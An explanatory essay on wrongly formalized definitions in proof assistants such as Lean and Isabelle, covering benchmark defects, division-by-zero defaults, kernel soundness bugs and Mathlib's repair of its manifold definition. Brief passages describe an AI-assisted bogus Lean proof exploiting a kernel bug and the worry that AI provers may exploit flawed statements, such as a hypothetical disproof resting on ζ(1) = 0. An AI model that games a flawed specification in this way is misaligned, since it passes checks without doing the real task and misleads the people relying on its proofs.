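# Wrong definitions in machine-checked libraries and what is built on them

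## What a proof checker establishes and what it leaves open

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language and checking it step by step. Lean, Isabelle, Rocq and the HOL family are among the best known. Mathematicians use them to make sure that a long proof has no gaps, and engineers use them to prove that software does what it should. Testing alone can rarely show this, because there are usually too many possible inputs to try.

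Users mostly write definitions and theorems. A definition introduces a new term using earlier ones. For example, a prime is a natural number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. A theorem is a statement with a proof. The kernel, a small program at the core of the proof assistant, checks every step of that proof against the rules of the logic. Users don't have to trust the rest of the system, or an AI model that suggests proofs, to get the proof right, because the kernel checks it.

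Almost all users build on shared libraries of definitions and theorems. The main one for Lean is Mathlib, and someone who proves a new theorem about primes will normally use its definition of "prime". In software verification, the theorem states that a program meets its specification, which is the formal statement of what the program must do or must never do. Specifications consist of definitions too. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets it, and the kernel will correctly accept a proof that it does.

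*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Lean's kernel checks the proof, but people have to determine the meaning. When they get it wrong, the result is a misformalized definition, which the kernel accepts even though it does not capture the concept indicated by its name or documentation.

### Goldbach in two lines

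A newcomer to Lean's chat forum, rzeta0 (2024), in *definitions are not proved*, worried that definitions might contradict the axioms, or one another, given that nobody ever proves a definition. Another user, Ilmārs Cīrulis, replied that a definition only names something, and a name cannot contradict anything. Daniel Weber then described what he took to be the real problem, with a deliberately silly example. Goldbach's conjecture is the claim, open since 1742, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Weber's Lean version begins:

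`def GoldbachConjecture : Prop := 1 + 1 = 2`

`Prop` is Lean's type of statements, and whatever follows `:=` is what the new name stands for. So `GoldbachConjecture` is now a name for the statement that 1 + 1 = 2. The proof takes one more line:

`theorem goldbach : GoldbachConjecture := rfl`

The last word, short for "reflexivity", makes Lean check whether both sides of the equation compute to the same value. They do, so the kernel accepts the theorem. Anyone who reads only the second line sees a machine-checked proof of a famous open problem.

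This example would fool nobody, but Weber added that real cases can be much more subtly wrong. For example, a formal statement could say that for every even n greater than 2 there are primes p and q with p + q = n, but rely on a library that counts 1 as a prime. The statement would look right but be easier to prove, because 1 + (n − 1) would suffice whenever n − 1 is prime. A reader who looked only at the statement would miss the error, which is in the library's definition of a prime. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for anyone who claims a proof, says that it is very easy to write down something complicated, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove a statement that is not the Riemann hypothesis.

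### Why a definition cannot break the logic

An axiom is a statement that users accept without proof, and it can damage the logic far more than a definition can.

A definition has the form c := t, where c is a new name and t is an expression in names that already exist. Replacing c with t throughout any proof of a statement P(c) gives a proof of P(t) that uses only the existing names. So anyone who can prove P(c) with the definition could already prove P(t) without it.

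If P does not mention c, the rewriting leaves P unchanged, so P is provable with the definition only if it was provable without it. This applies to False, from which every other statement follows, so a consistent logic stays consistent. If P does mention c, the theorem amounts to P(t), whatever the name c may suggest. For example, `goldbach` amounts to 1 + 1 = 2. Replacing t with something else changes the meaning of every theorem that mentions c, even though the wording of those theorems stays the same.

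Unlike a definition, an axiom has no term t that can be substituted for its name. A user can postulate that 1 = 2 and from that prove both Goldbach's conjecture, properly stated, and its negation. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* cautions that false or mutually inconsistent axioms undermine the foundations of every proof. But the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, and a reader can compare the list with the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. The command reports no axioms for Weber's toy theorem `goldbach`, which is the best result this check can give.

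Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on Isabelle for decades, gives much the same account in *The concept of definition*. He writes that people now expect a definition, however lousy, not to introduce an inconsistency, and that users have to take responsibility for the rest. He gives the example of a formal proof that all widgets are stable, which isn't good for much if there are no widgets or if the definition of "stable" fits everything. If there are no widgets, the theorem is vacuous, meaning it is true only because nothing can meet its conditions.

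The rewriting argument assumes that c does not occur inside t, even indirectly, and proof assistants have to check for that. Isabelle once failed to, in a case that Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu found in 2015 and Paulson retells. They declared a truth value c without defining it, defined a type whose elements are True and c, and then defined c as "not all elements of this type are equal". If c is true, the type has a single element, so c is false. If c is false, the type has two elements, so c is true. This contradiction made it possible to prove 1 = 0 in Isabelle. The developers tightened the rules from the 2016 version on, and no user's work was lost. Isabelle's checker should have rejected that definition, but Weber's definition breaks no rule, and no tightening of the rules would catch it.

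A wrong definition does not affect the truth of a theorem whose statement does not depend on it. Paulson makes this point about division, since many proof assistants set x/0 = 0. That convention cannot affect the truth of a formula that does not contain the division symbol. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n greater than 2, and its known proofs use modular forms. If a formal proof defined "modular form" wrongly and the kernel accepted it, the proof would still establish the theorem, because the statement involves only whole numbers, addition, powers and order.

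A reader therefore has to check the statement dependencies, which are all the definitions reached by unfolding the theorem's statement, but not the definitions that occur only inside its proof. For a proof of several million lines, this leaves much less to check. Which definitions matter depends on the theorem, so that bad definition of "modular form", harmless inside a proof, becomes harmful if someone later uses it in the statement of a new result. Even a short list of statement dependencies still has to be read because, as the Lean community points out, Lean's syntax is flexible enough for someone to replace the natural numbers or their operations and then present a line that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

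### Kernel bugs are a different failure

A proof checker's kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. A soundness bug lets the kernel accept a proof of False, and therefore of any statement, including one whose definitions are correct. Lean had several such bugs in the summer of 2026. They are easy to confuse with wrong definitions because both problems can be described as a computer approving something wrong.

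On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with the help of AI. Collatz conjectured that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of False on July 28, and that the Lean team pushed a fix within an hour of his report. When the kernel processed a certain kind of nested data type, it dropped any parameters that the type's fields did not mention, so a malformed term in one of those parameters could go unchecked. The same trick would have worked for any other conjecture.

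Kumar's file also passed nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, but only in a week-old copy. That copy had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both kernels' bugs at the same spot. De Moura concludes that checking with a second kernel still works, since the attack needed a different bug in each program. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was less impressed by independent checkers and knew of no case in which one had detected an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed.

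The evidence since then mostly favours de Moura. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI model specialized in cybersecurity to search the Lean kernel for further mistakes, and nanoda caught all of those that de Moura listed on August 1. Three weeks later, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) recorded one more bogus proof that nanoda had also accepted, and two exploits of a different bug that it had caught. Paulson may still be right in a narrow sense, because researchers found these bugs by looking for them and no second checker was the first to reveal one. But for someone deciding whether to believe a suspicious proof, it matters more that nanoda rejects most of the known bogus proofs.

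*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a Lean bug that looks similar but is a different kind of problem. It shows a few lines of Lean that "prove" Fermat's theorem using a function that extracts part of a string. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function returns the empty string according to its logical definition, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Together, the two results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, which is a contradiction. The firm stresses that the kernel was not at fault. The proof used a feature that trusts the result of compiled code, and Lean records each such use as an extra axiom, which `#print axioms` revealed.

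Another kernel, a list of axioms or a patch can remedy a checker's failures from inside the system, but none of these can fix a wrong definition. Every kernel receives the same text, in which `GoldbachConjecture` unfolds to 1 + 1 = 2, so any additional checker would also correctly accept `goldbach`. The Lean Language Reference describes a series of checks, from the tick marks in the editor to comparator, a tool that builds an untrusted proof in isolation and compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. With each check it repeats, in some form, the proviso that the formal statement has to be the right one. The Lean and Mathlib communities treated the correctness of the statement as a separate item when they vouched for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, in a declaration reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026).

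### Where definitions enter a safety guarantee

Some researchers want to apply this kind of proof to AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests cannot give enough confidence in highly capable systems, because testers may miss the inputs that lead to disaster. It proposes a guarantee with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, and a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The strongest certificate is a formal proof, while weaker ones are bounds of the form "in world model W, the system violates specification S with probability at most p".

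W and S are names, so what holds for c and t above also holds for them. The safety specification S consists entirely of definitions, and so does the world model W wherever people write it in a formal language. The verifier has the same role as the kernel. It can have bugs, and a second verifier can help find them, but it has no access to the intended meanings of W and S.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that never takes an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed. Stating this formally requires definitions of harm and causation, and the guarantee would depend heavily on both. They grant that neither is easy to formalize in general, and that "harm" has borderline cases on which people disagree. Their proposal also allows neural networks as parts of a specification, to represent human concepts that nobody can write down by hand. Such a network still fixes what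 "harm" means in the theorem, but a reader cannot unfold it into a definition they can understand.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose ways to deal with possible errors in the formal description. One can use several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. For the world model, they give a formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system satisfies its specification over n steps in the model, then one should believe that it will do so in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and n is 100,000, that is about 90 percent. The formula accounts for errors in the world model but not in the specification, so the 90 percent is the probability that the system meets the specification as written, even if its definition of harm is incomplete. The world model need not make up for such an omission,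 because Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover only effects relevant to the safety specification.

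## How a definition can be wrong and still be accepted

People usually get definitions wrong in small ways, such as leaving out a condition, swapping two quantifiers or picking a similar concept from the library. The result is a valid definition of something else, so the kernel accepts it.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) collects many such mistakes from five sets of problems used to measure how well AI systems prove theorems in Lean. Most are in the statements of single problems rather than in shared libraries, but a hypothesis in a theorem can be wrong in the same ways as a definition.

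### Definitions of something else

A definition is too general when it covers objects that the concept excludes. For example, a programmer might represent a pentagon by a list of its corners:

`def IsPentagon (corners : List Point) : Prop := corners.length = 5`

If a definition of "pentagon" allows a side of length zero, a square with corners A, B, C and D counts as a pentagon when its corners are listed as A, A, B, C, D, because the side from A to A has length zero. Paulson gives this as a reason why mathematicians insist that every side of a polygon has positive length. The harm from the error depends on where the definition appears in a theorem. The error makes "Every pentagon has property P" a stronger claim, which may be false. It weakens "This program always draws a pentagon", because a program that draws only squares can now satisfy the claim.

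A more general statement isn't always a mistake. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count as a defect an exercise about a linear map T on a vector space V, because the Lean version omits the condition that V is finite-dimensional. They write that the result needs this condition, but it holds without it. The exercise asks for a subspace of V that shares only 0 with the null space of T and that T maps onto its whole range. Any complement of the null space has both properties, and the axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms, implies that every subspace of a vector space has a complement. The Lean version is therefore a true theorem that also covers infinite-dimensional spaces.

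A definition can also be too restrictive and leave out objects that belong. Someone might define a composite number as a product of two factors greater than 1, and put the smaller factor first:

`def Composite (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ a b, 1 < a ∧ a < b ∧ n = a * b`

Suppose a library defines a composite number as a product ab with 1 < a < b. This definition correctly includes 6, 8 and 12, but it excludes 4, 9, 25 and every other square of a prime, because a < b rules out equal factors. A theorem about all composite numbers then omits these squares, and may be easier to prove than it should be.

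Swapping two quantifiers changes a definition much more than its appearance suggests. A function f is continuous at a if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that f(x) is within ε of f(a) whenever x is within δ of a. Here δ may depend on ε. In the following version it may not:

`def Cont (f : ℝ → ℝ) (a : ℝ) : Prop := ∃ δ > 0, ∀ ε > 0, ∀ x, |x - a| < δ → |f x - f a| < ε`

If a definition of continuity at a point a puts "there exists δ" before "for every ε", a single δ has to work for every ε, however small, so f(x) has to equal f(a) for all x within δ of a. The function f(x) = x is continuous everywhere but fails this condition at every point. Constant functions satisfy it, so someone who tested the definition only on constant functions would not notice the mistake.

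Conventions cause trouble of a different sort, because both versions can be reasonable. Mathematicians usually number a sequence from 1, while Lean's lists and finite index types start at 0. Consider a function with the name "sum of the first n terms":

`def sumFirst (a : ℕ → ℕ) (n : ℕ) : ℕ := ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, a i`

When terms are indexed from 0, the sum of the first n terms runs from a₀ through aₙ₋₁. If aᵢ = i and n = 3, the result is 3, but a reader who counts from 1 expects 6. *Mathlib as a source of definitions* (Chow, 2025) mentions the normalization of the Fourier transform as a similar case. Some authors multiply f(x) by e^(−2πixw) before integrating, and others by e^(−ixw). For f(x) = e^(−πx²), the first convention gives the same function, e^(−πw²), and the second gives e^(−w²/4π). *Documenting lean pitfalls* (Voss, 2025) lists distance as another trap for beginners. If a user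 represents points of the plane by the type `Fin 2 → ℝ`, Mathlib's distance from (0, 0) to (3, 4) is 4, the larger of the two coordinate differences. To get the familiar answer, 5, the user needs the type `EuclideanSpace`.

People also confuse a standard concept with a similar one. A set of real numbers is closed if it contains all its limit points, which are the numbers that other members of the set come arbitrarily close to. It is compact if it is closed and bounded, and perfect if it is closed and every member is a limit point. The set {0} is closed and compact but not perfect, and the real line is closed and perfect but not compact. The interval from 0 to 1, including its endpoints, has all three properties, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

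The exercise collection ProofNet predates Mathlib's definition of a perfect set, so its makers wrote their own, which amounts to this:

`def IsPerfect (C : Set ℝ) : Prop := IsClosed C ∧ C = {x | ClusterPt x (𝓟 C)}`

In words, C is closed and equal to its set of cluster points. Ammanamanchi and colleagues regard this as interchangeable, on paper, with Mathlib's later `Perfect`. The two are equivalent if "cluster point" means limit point, which Mathlib calls `AccPt`. But Mathlib's `ClusterPt` counts every member of a set as a cluster point of that set, even an isolated one. If ProofNet used `ClusterPt`, as seems likely, its "perfect" meant only "closed", and {0} counted as perfect. The exercise was to show that every closed set is the union of a perfect set and a countable one. Under that definition it would be trivial, because every closed set is the union of itself and the empty set.

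Sometimes the definition is right except that it lacks a condition on the inputs. One problem in the benchmark FormalMath concerns sequences in which, for every positive whole number n, the terms aₙ whose index divides n add up to 2ⁿ. Such a sequence begins 2, 2, 6, 12, and the task is to prove that n always divides aₙ. The Lean version puts no lower limit on n:

`def DivisorSums (a : ℕ → ℕ) : Prop := ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n`

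Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that the definition lets n be 0. Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so for n = 0 the left side is 0 while the right side is 2⁰ = 1. No sequence meets the definition, so the theorem is vacuous. In another problem, a missing condition made the statement false instead. The problem is to show that the segments between 997 points in a plane have at least 1991 different midpoints, but the first Lean version allowed all the points to coincide.

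### Anything follows from an impossible hypothesis

An earlier version of the benchmark CombiBench contained another condition that nothing could meet. The problem is about an infinite word W in two letters that repeats with minimal period N, where N is greater than 2ⁿ. The Lean version expressed minimality like this:

`def MinimalPeriod (W : ℤ → Fin 2) (N : ℕ) : Prop := Function.Periodic W N ∧ ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N'`

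The intended meaning is that W has period N and no smaller positive period. But the word "positive" is missing, and every word has period 0, since shifting it by no places changes nothing. So the only minimal period any word can have is 0, which the condition N > 2ⁿ rules out. The proof then goes as follows:

1. N is greater than 2ⁿ, so 0 is less than N.
2. By minimality, applied to N' = 0, W does not have period 0.
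3. For every k, W(k + 0) = W(k), so W does have period 0.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

The problem is to prove that W contains at least n words of a special kind, but none of the four steps mentions such words. For any W and N that meet the hypotheses, the same steps would also prove that W contains no such words, or that 1 = 2.

Lean reports success, and `#print axioms` shows nothing suspicious, because the proof is valid. The theorem has the form "if H, then C", which is true whenever H is false. The kernel checks that C follows from H. It does not check whether anything satisfies H, and no algorithm can decide that for every H. CombiBench's maintainers have since corrected the problem.

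### Why libraries let 1/0 equal 0

In Lean, as in most proof assistants, a function has to return a value for every input of its type. Since 0 is a real number, 1/0 must have a value, so a library has to choose a default. The table shows some of Mathlib's choices.

| Expression | Value in Mathlib | Ordinary mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 1/0 | 0 | undefined |
| 5 − 10, as natural numbers | 0 | no natural number |
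| 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … | 0 | diverges |
| 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … | 0 | log 2 |
| integral of 1/x from 0 to 1 | 0 | diverges |
| square root of −1, as a real number | 0 | no real number |
| log(−2), as a real number | log 2 | no real number |

The subtraction rule comes from Lean itself, and Lean's *Natural numbers* gives 5 − 10 = 0 as an example. For series, Mathlib's documentation page *Infinite sum and product in a topological monoid* gives the sum if there is one "or 0 otherwise". The sum must not depend on the order of the terms, and the page lists the alternating series in the table as one that fails this condition. A user who wants log 2 has to ask explicitly for a sum taken in order. Mathlib also defines the integral of any non-integrable function as 0.

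These values are worth looking up. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who wrote a program to find misused default values, list log x as 0 for every negative x, but Mathlib uses log |x|. They also give 0 for the arcsine outside the range from −1 to 1, where Mathlib returns π/2 or −π/2. A participant in a 2015 mailing-list discussion thought that systems of the HOL family left 1/0 undefined. Arthan (2015), in *Adventures in Formalization 4*, corrected him, explaining that these systems set the inverse of 0 to 0.

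A FAQ on division by zero in type theory by Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who promotes Lean among mathematicians, has become the standard defence of Lean's approach. Buzzard explains that Lean's slash is a different function from mathematicians' division. It returns 0 when the denominator is 0 and agrees with their division otherwise. Like other definitions, this one cannot lead to a contradiction.

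Defining x/0 as 0 makes some theorems simpler to use. The rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds for every c, because for c = 0 it reduces to 0 = 0 + 0. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, adds the law (a/b)(c/d) = (ac)/(bd). Anyone who uses these laws doesn't have to prove that the denominators are not 0. Arthan also says that the convention makes it easiest to include division in decision procedures, programs that automatically settle all formulas of a certain kind.

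Some laws, such as x/x = 1, still require x to be nonzero. This requirement blocks the well-known fake proofs of 1 = 0 in Lean. Such a proof typically starts from a true equation like 1 · 0 = 0 · 0 and cancels the 0, but the cancellation theorem requires a proof that the cancelled factor is not 0, and there isn't one. So the user checks for zero when applying a theorem instead of when writing the fraction.

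The alternatives are stricter but take more work. A library can make division take a third argument, a proof that the denominator is not 0. When Boldt (2025) complained about Mathlib's defaults in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, Jireh Loreaux invited him to write 1/((2/3) + (4/5)) with a version of division that accepts only invertible denominators. That requires a proof for each of the three denominators, including the sum. The proof assistant PVS gives division a type that excludes zero denominators, and generates conditions the user has to prove. A free logic lets one reason about whether an expression has a value, but Paulson notes that even x = x then holds only once one knows x is defined.

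Leaving the result empty can also lead to odd theorems. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean*, a collection of true but absurd theorems, includes one about a subtraction that returns "no answer" when the result would be negative. Mathlib encodes "no answer" in the same way as infinity, so one can prove that 2 − 3 is infinite. Few of the people who build theorem provers now want to give up default values, and their experience is strong evidence that the convention works in theorem provers. But Wayne warns in *divide by zero* that a good convention for a theorem prover need not be a good one for a programming language.

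### When a default value gets into a statement

Boldt's main concern was that readers could misunderstand a statement, rather than that a proof could be invalid. When he sees a/b = 0, he concludes that a = 0, and it does not occur to him that b might be 0. Bhavik Mehta conceded the point in the same discussion. He wrote that Lean will not accept an incorrect proof because of a default value, but it may accept a correct proof of a dubious statement. This happens when the statement uses an expression without including the condition that gives it its ordinary meaning.

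In the best-known example, an error was narrowly avoided. The Riemann zeta function ζ(s) starts as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to all complex numbers except s = 1, where it has no finite value. The Riemann hypothesis states that ζ(s) = 0 only at the negative even integers and at points with real part ½. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) recount in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that the Lean version Loeffler first announced stated, in effect, that if s is not a negative even integer and ζ(s) = 0, then s has real part ½.

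Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that Lean's statement of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude s = 1. Lean's ζ has a value there, but nobody had chosen it or knew what it was. If it had been 0, s = 1 would have been a counterexample, and a short proof would have refuted the formal statement but not the Riemann hypothesis itself.

Loeffler and Stoll traced the value through the construction. It uses an intermediate function Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s), where Λ₀ is finite everywhere, and ζ(s) is Λ(s) times a factor that equals 1 at s = 1. At that point the last fraction is 1/0, which Lean sets to 0, so ζ(1) = Λ₀(1) − 1. After what they call a lengthy and quite delicate computation, they found that this equals ½(γ − log 4π), or about −0.98, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The announced statement was correct, but only by luck. Mathlib's current version includes the condition s ≠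 1, although it isn't strictly necessary.

Loeffler and Stoll worry that AI provers will exploit such oversights without anyone noticing. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI announces a petabyte-long, incomprehensible disproof of the Riemann hypothesis whose essence is that ζ(1) = 0.

It is hard to say how common the problem is. In about 10,000 benchmark problems, the program by Ammanamanchi and colleagues flagged 1,518 possible divisions by zero and 796 natural-number subtractions that might drop below zero. But a warning means only that the program could not prove the expression safe, and the 10,000 include several versions of the same problems. The program produced 4,833 warnings across all kinds of error and formally proved that something was wrong for 398 of them. Half of those 398 seem to concern stray axioms in a single benchmark.

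A missing condition can be deliberate. Boldt also brought up Mathlib's rule for changing variables in an integral, which equates two integrals without requiring that either exist. He feared that one might be 0 by default, because it does not exist, while the other is actually 0. Sébastien Gouëzel replied that a sane library should have a companion theorem nearby, and pointed to Mathlib's theorem that one function is integrable exactly when the other is. So either both integrals exist or both are 0 by default, and the rule means what it appears to mean. The average of a quantity such as harm is also an integral, so a user would need a similar theorem before trusting an average of 0.

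### Wrong or merely unusual

Newcomers regularly report default values as errors. Stanescu (2020) found a theorem in Lean's library that the standard part of an infinite hyperreal number is 0, and asked whether this was a typo. The hyperreals add infinitely large and infinitely small numbers to the real numbers, and the standard part of a finite hyperreal is the real number closest to it. An infinite hyperreal has no closest real number, so the library uses 0 as a default. Buzzard replied by asking whether Stanescu knew that 1/0 = 0 in Lean.

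One can tell a wrong definition from an unusual one by finding an input on which its result differs from what the name suggests. If the ordinary concept has no answer for that input, as with 1/0 or the infinite hyperreals, the default value contradicts nothing. If the ordinary concept has a different answer, the documentation has to announce the difference. Mathlib's sum of 0 for the alternating series passes this test, although calculus textbooks give log 2, because the documentation states the stricter requirement and mentions that series. `Composite` fails because it excludes 4, which is composite, without warning the reader.

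Documentation can itself be wrong, because the kernel doesn't check it. Mathlib's page on infinite sums has a comment that a finite sum "is taken to be 1" if infinitely many of its terms are nonzero. The definition correctly gives 0. Someone or some tool evidently copied the comment from the version for products, where the value is 1.

When two formal definitions share a name, a proof that they are equivalent resolves the conflict. Chow considers equivalent definitions harmless but worries about inequivalent definitions, and Alex Meiburg added that "graph", "tree" and "polygon" each have many of these. In the same discussion, Buzzard said it made sense for Mathlib to become a canonical source for every definition in mathematics. James Hanson called the idea ridiculous, partly because Mathlib defines basic concepts in unorthodox ways for technical reasons. Being unorthodox doesn't make these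 definitions wrong, but it is a good reason not to assume that a Mathlib name has its textbook meaning.

Documenting a convention also doesn't prevent errors in the definitions that use it. Another FormalMath problem compares the set M of all numbers of the form a² + 1 with the set N of all numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N consists of 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. M has the same elements except 1, so it is a proper part of N. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout. For b = 1, 2 and 3, b² − 4b would be negative, so Lean's subtraction gives 0, as documented, and the whole expression equals 5. The formal definition of N is therefore wrong, because it omits 1 and 2, which makes N a proper part of M instead.

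## Wrong definitions found in mathematical libraries and how they were repaired

Repairing a wrong definition in a shared library can break work that other people have built on it, whereas a wrong definition in a benchmark problem usually spoils only that problem. The best-documented example in a library is Mathlib's definition of a manifold, which its developers repaired in the summer of 2025 after two months of discussion.

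### A smooth manifold with a fractal edge

A manifold is a space that looks flat if you zoom in far enough. The Earth's surface is one, and flat maps, called charts, can cover all of it. The manifold is smooth if, wherever two charts overlap, you can differentiate the conversion between them as many times as you like. A disc with its edge is a manifold with boundary, because near a point on the edge it looks like half of the plane. A square also has corners, and near a corner it looks like a quarter of the plane.

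Mathlib covers all of these with one definition. Rothgang's *Differential geometry in mathlib* lists its components: the manifold M, a vector space E such as the plane, a local model H such as a half-plane, charts from M to H, and a map I, called the "model with corners", that places H inside E, where one can do calculus. The range of I is the part of E that H fills, and its shape determines what kinds of edge a manifold can have.

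Textbooks usually prescribe the range, for example as a half-space or a quadrant. Mathlib instead accepted any range that met a few conditions. An older version of Mathlib's *C^n manifolds (possibly with boundary or corners)* lists the two main ones: derivatives on the range had to be unique, and every point of the range had to be a limit of interior points. The page also says that developers could add more conditions if these proved useful.

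The fault was in the condition on derivatives. The derivative of a function at a point is the linear map that best approximates the function nearby. If the function is considered only on part of the plane, several linear maps can approximate it equally well. *Higher Order Differential Calculus in Mathlib* (Gouëzel, 2025) gives the example of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ on the horizontal axis. For any number α, the map (u, v) ↦ u + αv approximates f perfectly there, because v is always 0 on the axis. The derivative is unique if the directions from which one can approach the point within the set span the whole space.

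The span of a direction depends on which numbers can multiply it. In the complex plane, real multiples of the horizontal direction fill only the horizontal axis, but complex multiples fill the whole plane because multiplying by i rotates a direction by 90 degrees.

The region between the horizontal axis and a parabola, consisting of all numbers x + iy with 0 ≤ y ≤ x², is so thin near 0 that one can approach 0 only horizontally. The derivative at 0 is therefore unique over the complex numbers but not over the real numbers. Since the region also meets the other conditions, it qualified as the range of a complex model with corners but not of a real one. As a result, a complex manifold in Mathlib could fail to be a real manifold. In ordinary mathematics every complex manifold is also a real one, because a complex number is a pair of real numbers and complex-differentiable functions are also real-differentiable.

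Kudryashov (2021) had asked about this region in *Issues with manifolds*, but only over the real numbers, where the condition correctly excluded it. He also pointed out that complex manifolds with corners, such as closed triangles in the complex plane, did not fit Mathlib's design. Patrick Massot, one of Mathlib's maintainers, saw no need to care about them without a compelling reason. The condition on derivatives was already in place by then, so the fault lasted for almost four years, if not longer.

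The definition also admitted strange examples over the real numbers. A Koch snowflake is made by attaching a smaller triangle to the middle third of each side of an equilateral triangle, then repeating this forever on every new side. Its jagged edge is infinitely long and has no tangent at any point. Floris van Doorn, another Mathlib developer, noticed that the snowflake and its interior apparently counted as a smooth manifold. Gouëzel objected that it isn't smooth, but agreed after van Doorn replied that one can use the snowflake itself as the range and cover it with a single chart. With one chart, there are no conversions between different charts that could fail to be smooth. And however jagged the edge is, one can approach each of its points from inside along directions that span the plane.

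### Two months of argument about the repair

In *Fixing the definition of models with corners*, posted to the Lean forum on April 29, 2025, Rothgang (2025) wrote that the definition was wrong because it was too general. Gouëzel had already proposed requiring the range to be convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Rothgang and van Doorn had since realized that this might be too restrictive, because complex geometers study manifolds with a curved boundary. Over the real numbers, a change of coordinates can straighten the boundary, but complex-differentiable changes of coordinates are much more rigid.

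Rothgang and van Doorn suggested describing the range as the set where finitely many smooth functions are all at most 0. Their first attempt would have introduced a new error by counting a line in the complex plane as a region with corners, because the real part of z and its negative are both at most 0 only where the real part is 0. To rule this out, they added the condition that wherever several of the functions are 0 at once, their derivatives must be linearly independent.

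Gouëzel thought this was far too specific. He asked why they couldn't just require unique derivatives over the real numbers as well. He thought a very detailed definition hides what is going on and makes proofs harder, because users have too many facts available and don't know which to use. He wanted to see a theorem for which the extra conditions mattered.

Van Doorn wanted to fix the concept itself. He was tired of choosing the weakest definition sufficient for the first N theorems and then changing it when theorem N + 1 needed more. His proposal covered every model space he knew of in the literature, and he asked whether anyone had a use for the generality beyond that. Gouëzel would accept any definition, as long as its basic properties were proved early on in Mathlib and users were told to rely on those.

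In June, Gouëzel himself supplied a theorem that needed a stronger condition. On a Riemannian manifold, curves have lengths, and the distance between two points is the greatest lower bound of the lengths of the paths joining them. This distance should agree with the manifold's existing notion of which points are close together. Gouëzel described a comb-shaped region where it doesn't. The teeth have height 1 and crowd towards a tooth at 0. The tips of neighbouring teeth can be arbitrarily close, but a path between them has to go down one tooth and up the other, so its length is about 2. Requiring the region to be convex prevents this, because a convex region contains the straight segment between any two of its points.

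Rothgang's summary of June 5, with the options that came up over the following two weeks, leaves these main choices:

| Repair | Is every complex manifold also real? | Does the snowflake still count? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also require unique derivatives over the real numbers | yes | yes | not enough for Riemannian distance |
| Require a convex range | yes | no | may exclude some complex manifolds with boundary |
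| Allow only straight-edged quadrants | yes | no | same exclusion, and needless detail in proofs |
| Allow curved quadrants | yes | no | not a standard definition |
| Keep the definition and make convexity a separate condition | only with the condition | yes, unless a theorem adds the condition | users must state it each time |

A more radical idea was to restrict manifolds to the real and complex numbers. This would have excluded Mathlib's manifolds over the p-adic numbers, number systems in which two numbers are close if a high power of a prime p divides their difference. Kevin Buzzard, who works with p-adic geometry, wasn't sure that anyone needed these manifolds. Antoine Chambert-Loir answered that Bourbaki's treatise on Lie groups uses them, and Rothgang promised that they would stay.

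Rothgang was visiting Massot for a month and hoped to work on Riemannian manifolds with him, but Gouëzel's work on the subject could not go into Mathlib until the definition was settled. By June 25, Rothgang was calling the question a bottleneck, and van Doorn had accepted convexity as almost perfect. Van Doorn saw a small risk that it excluded some complex manifolds with boundary, but Mathlib may not have been able to represent those anyway, because it uses the same model at every point of a manifold. On June 29, Rothgang asked van Doorn to merge the change.

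In slightly simplified form, the main condition in the current version of the Mathlib page is:

`if IsRCLikeNormedField 𝕜 then Convex ℝ (range I) else range I = univ`

Over the real or complex numbers, the range now has to be convex. This excludes the snowflake and the region under the parabola, which contains −1 + i and 1 + i but not their midpoint i. Over any other field, the range has to be the whole space, so those manifolds have no boundary. The range must also have a nonempty interior, since otherwise a line in the plane would qualify. Mathlib now proves the two old conditions as theorems.

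The new requirement is short and general, as Gouëzel wanted, but it was added because one more theorem needed one more condition, which is the pattern van Doorn had complained about.

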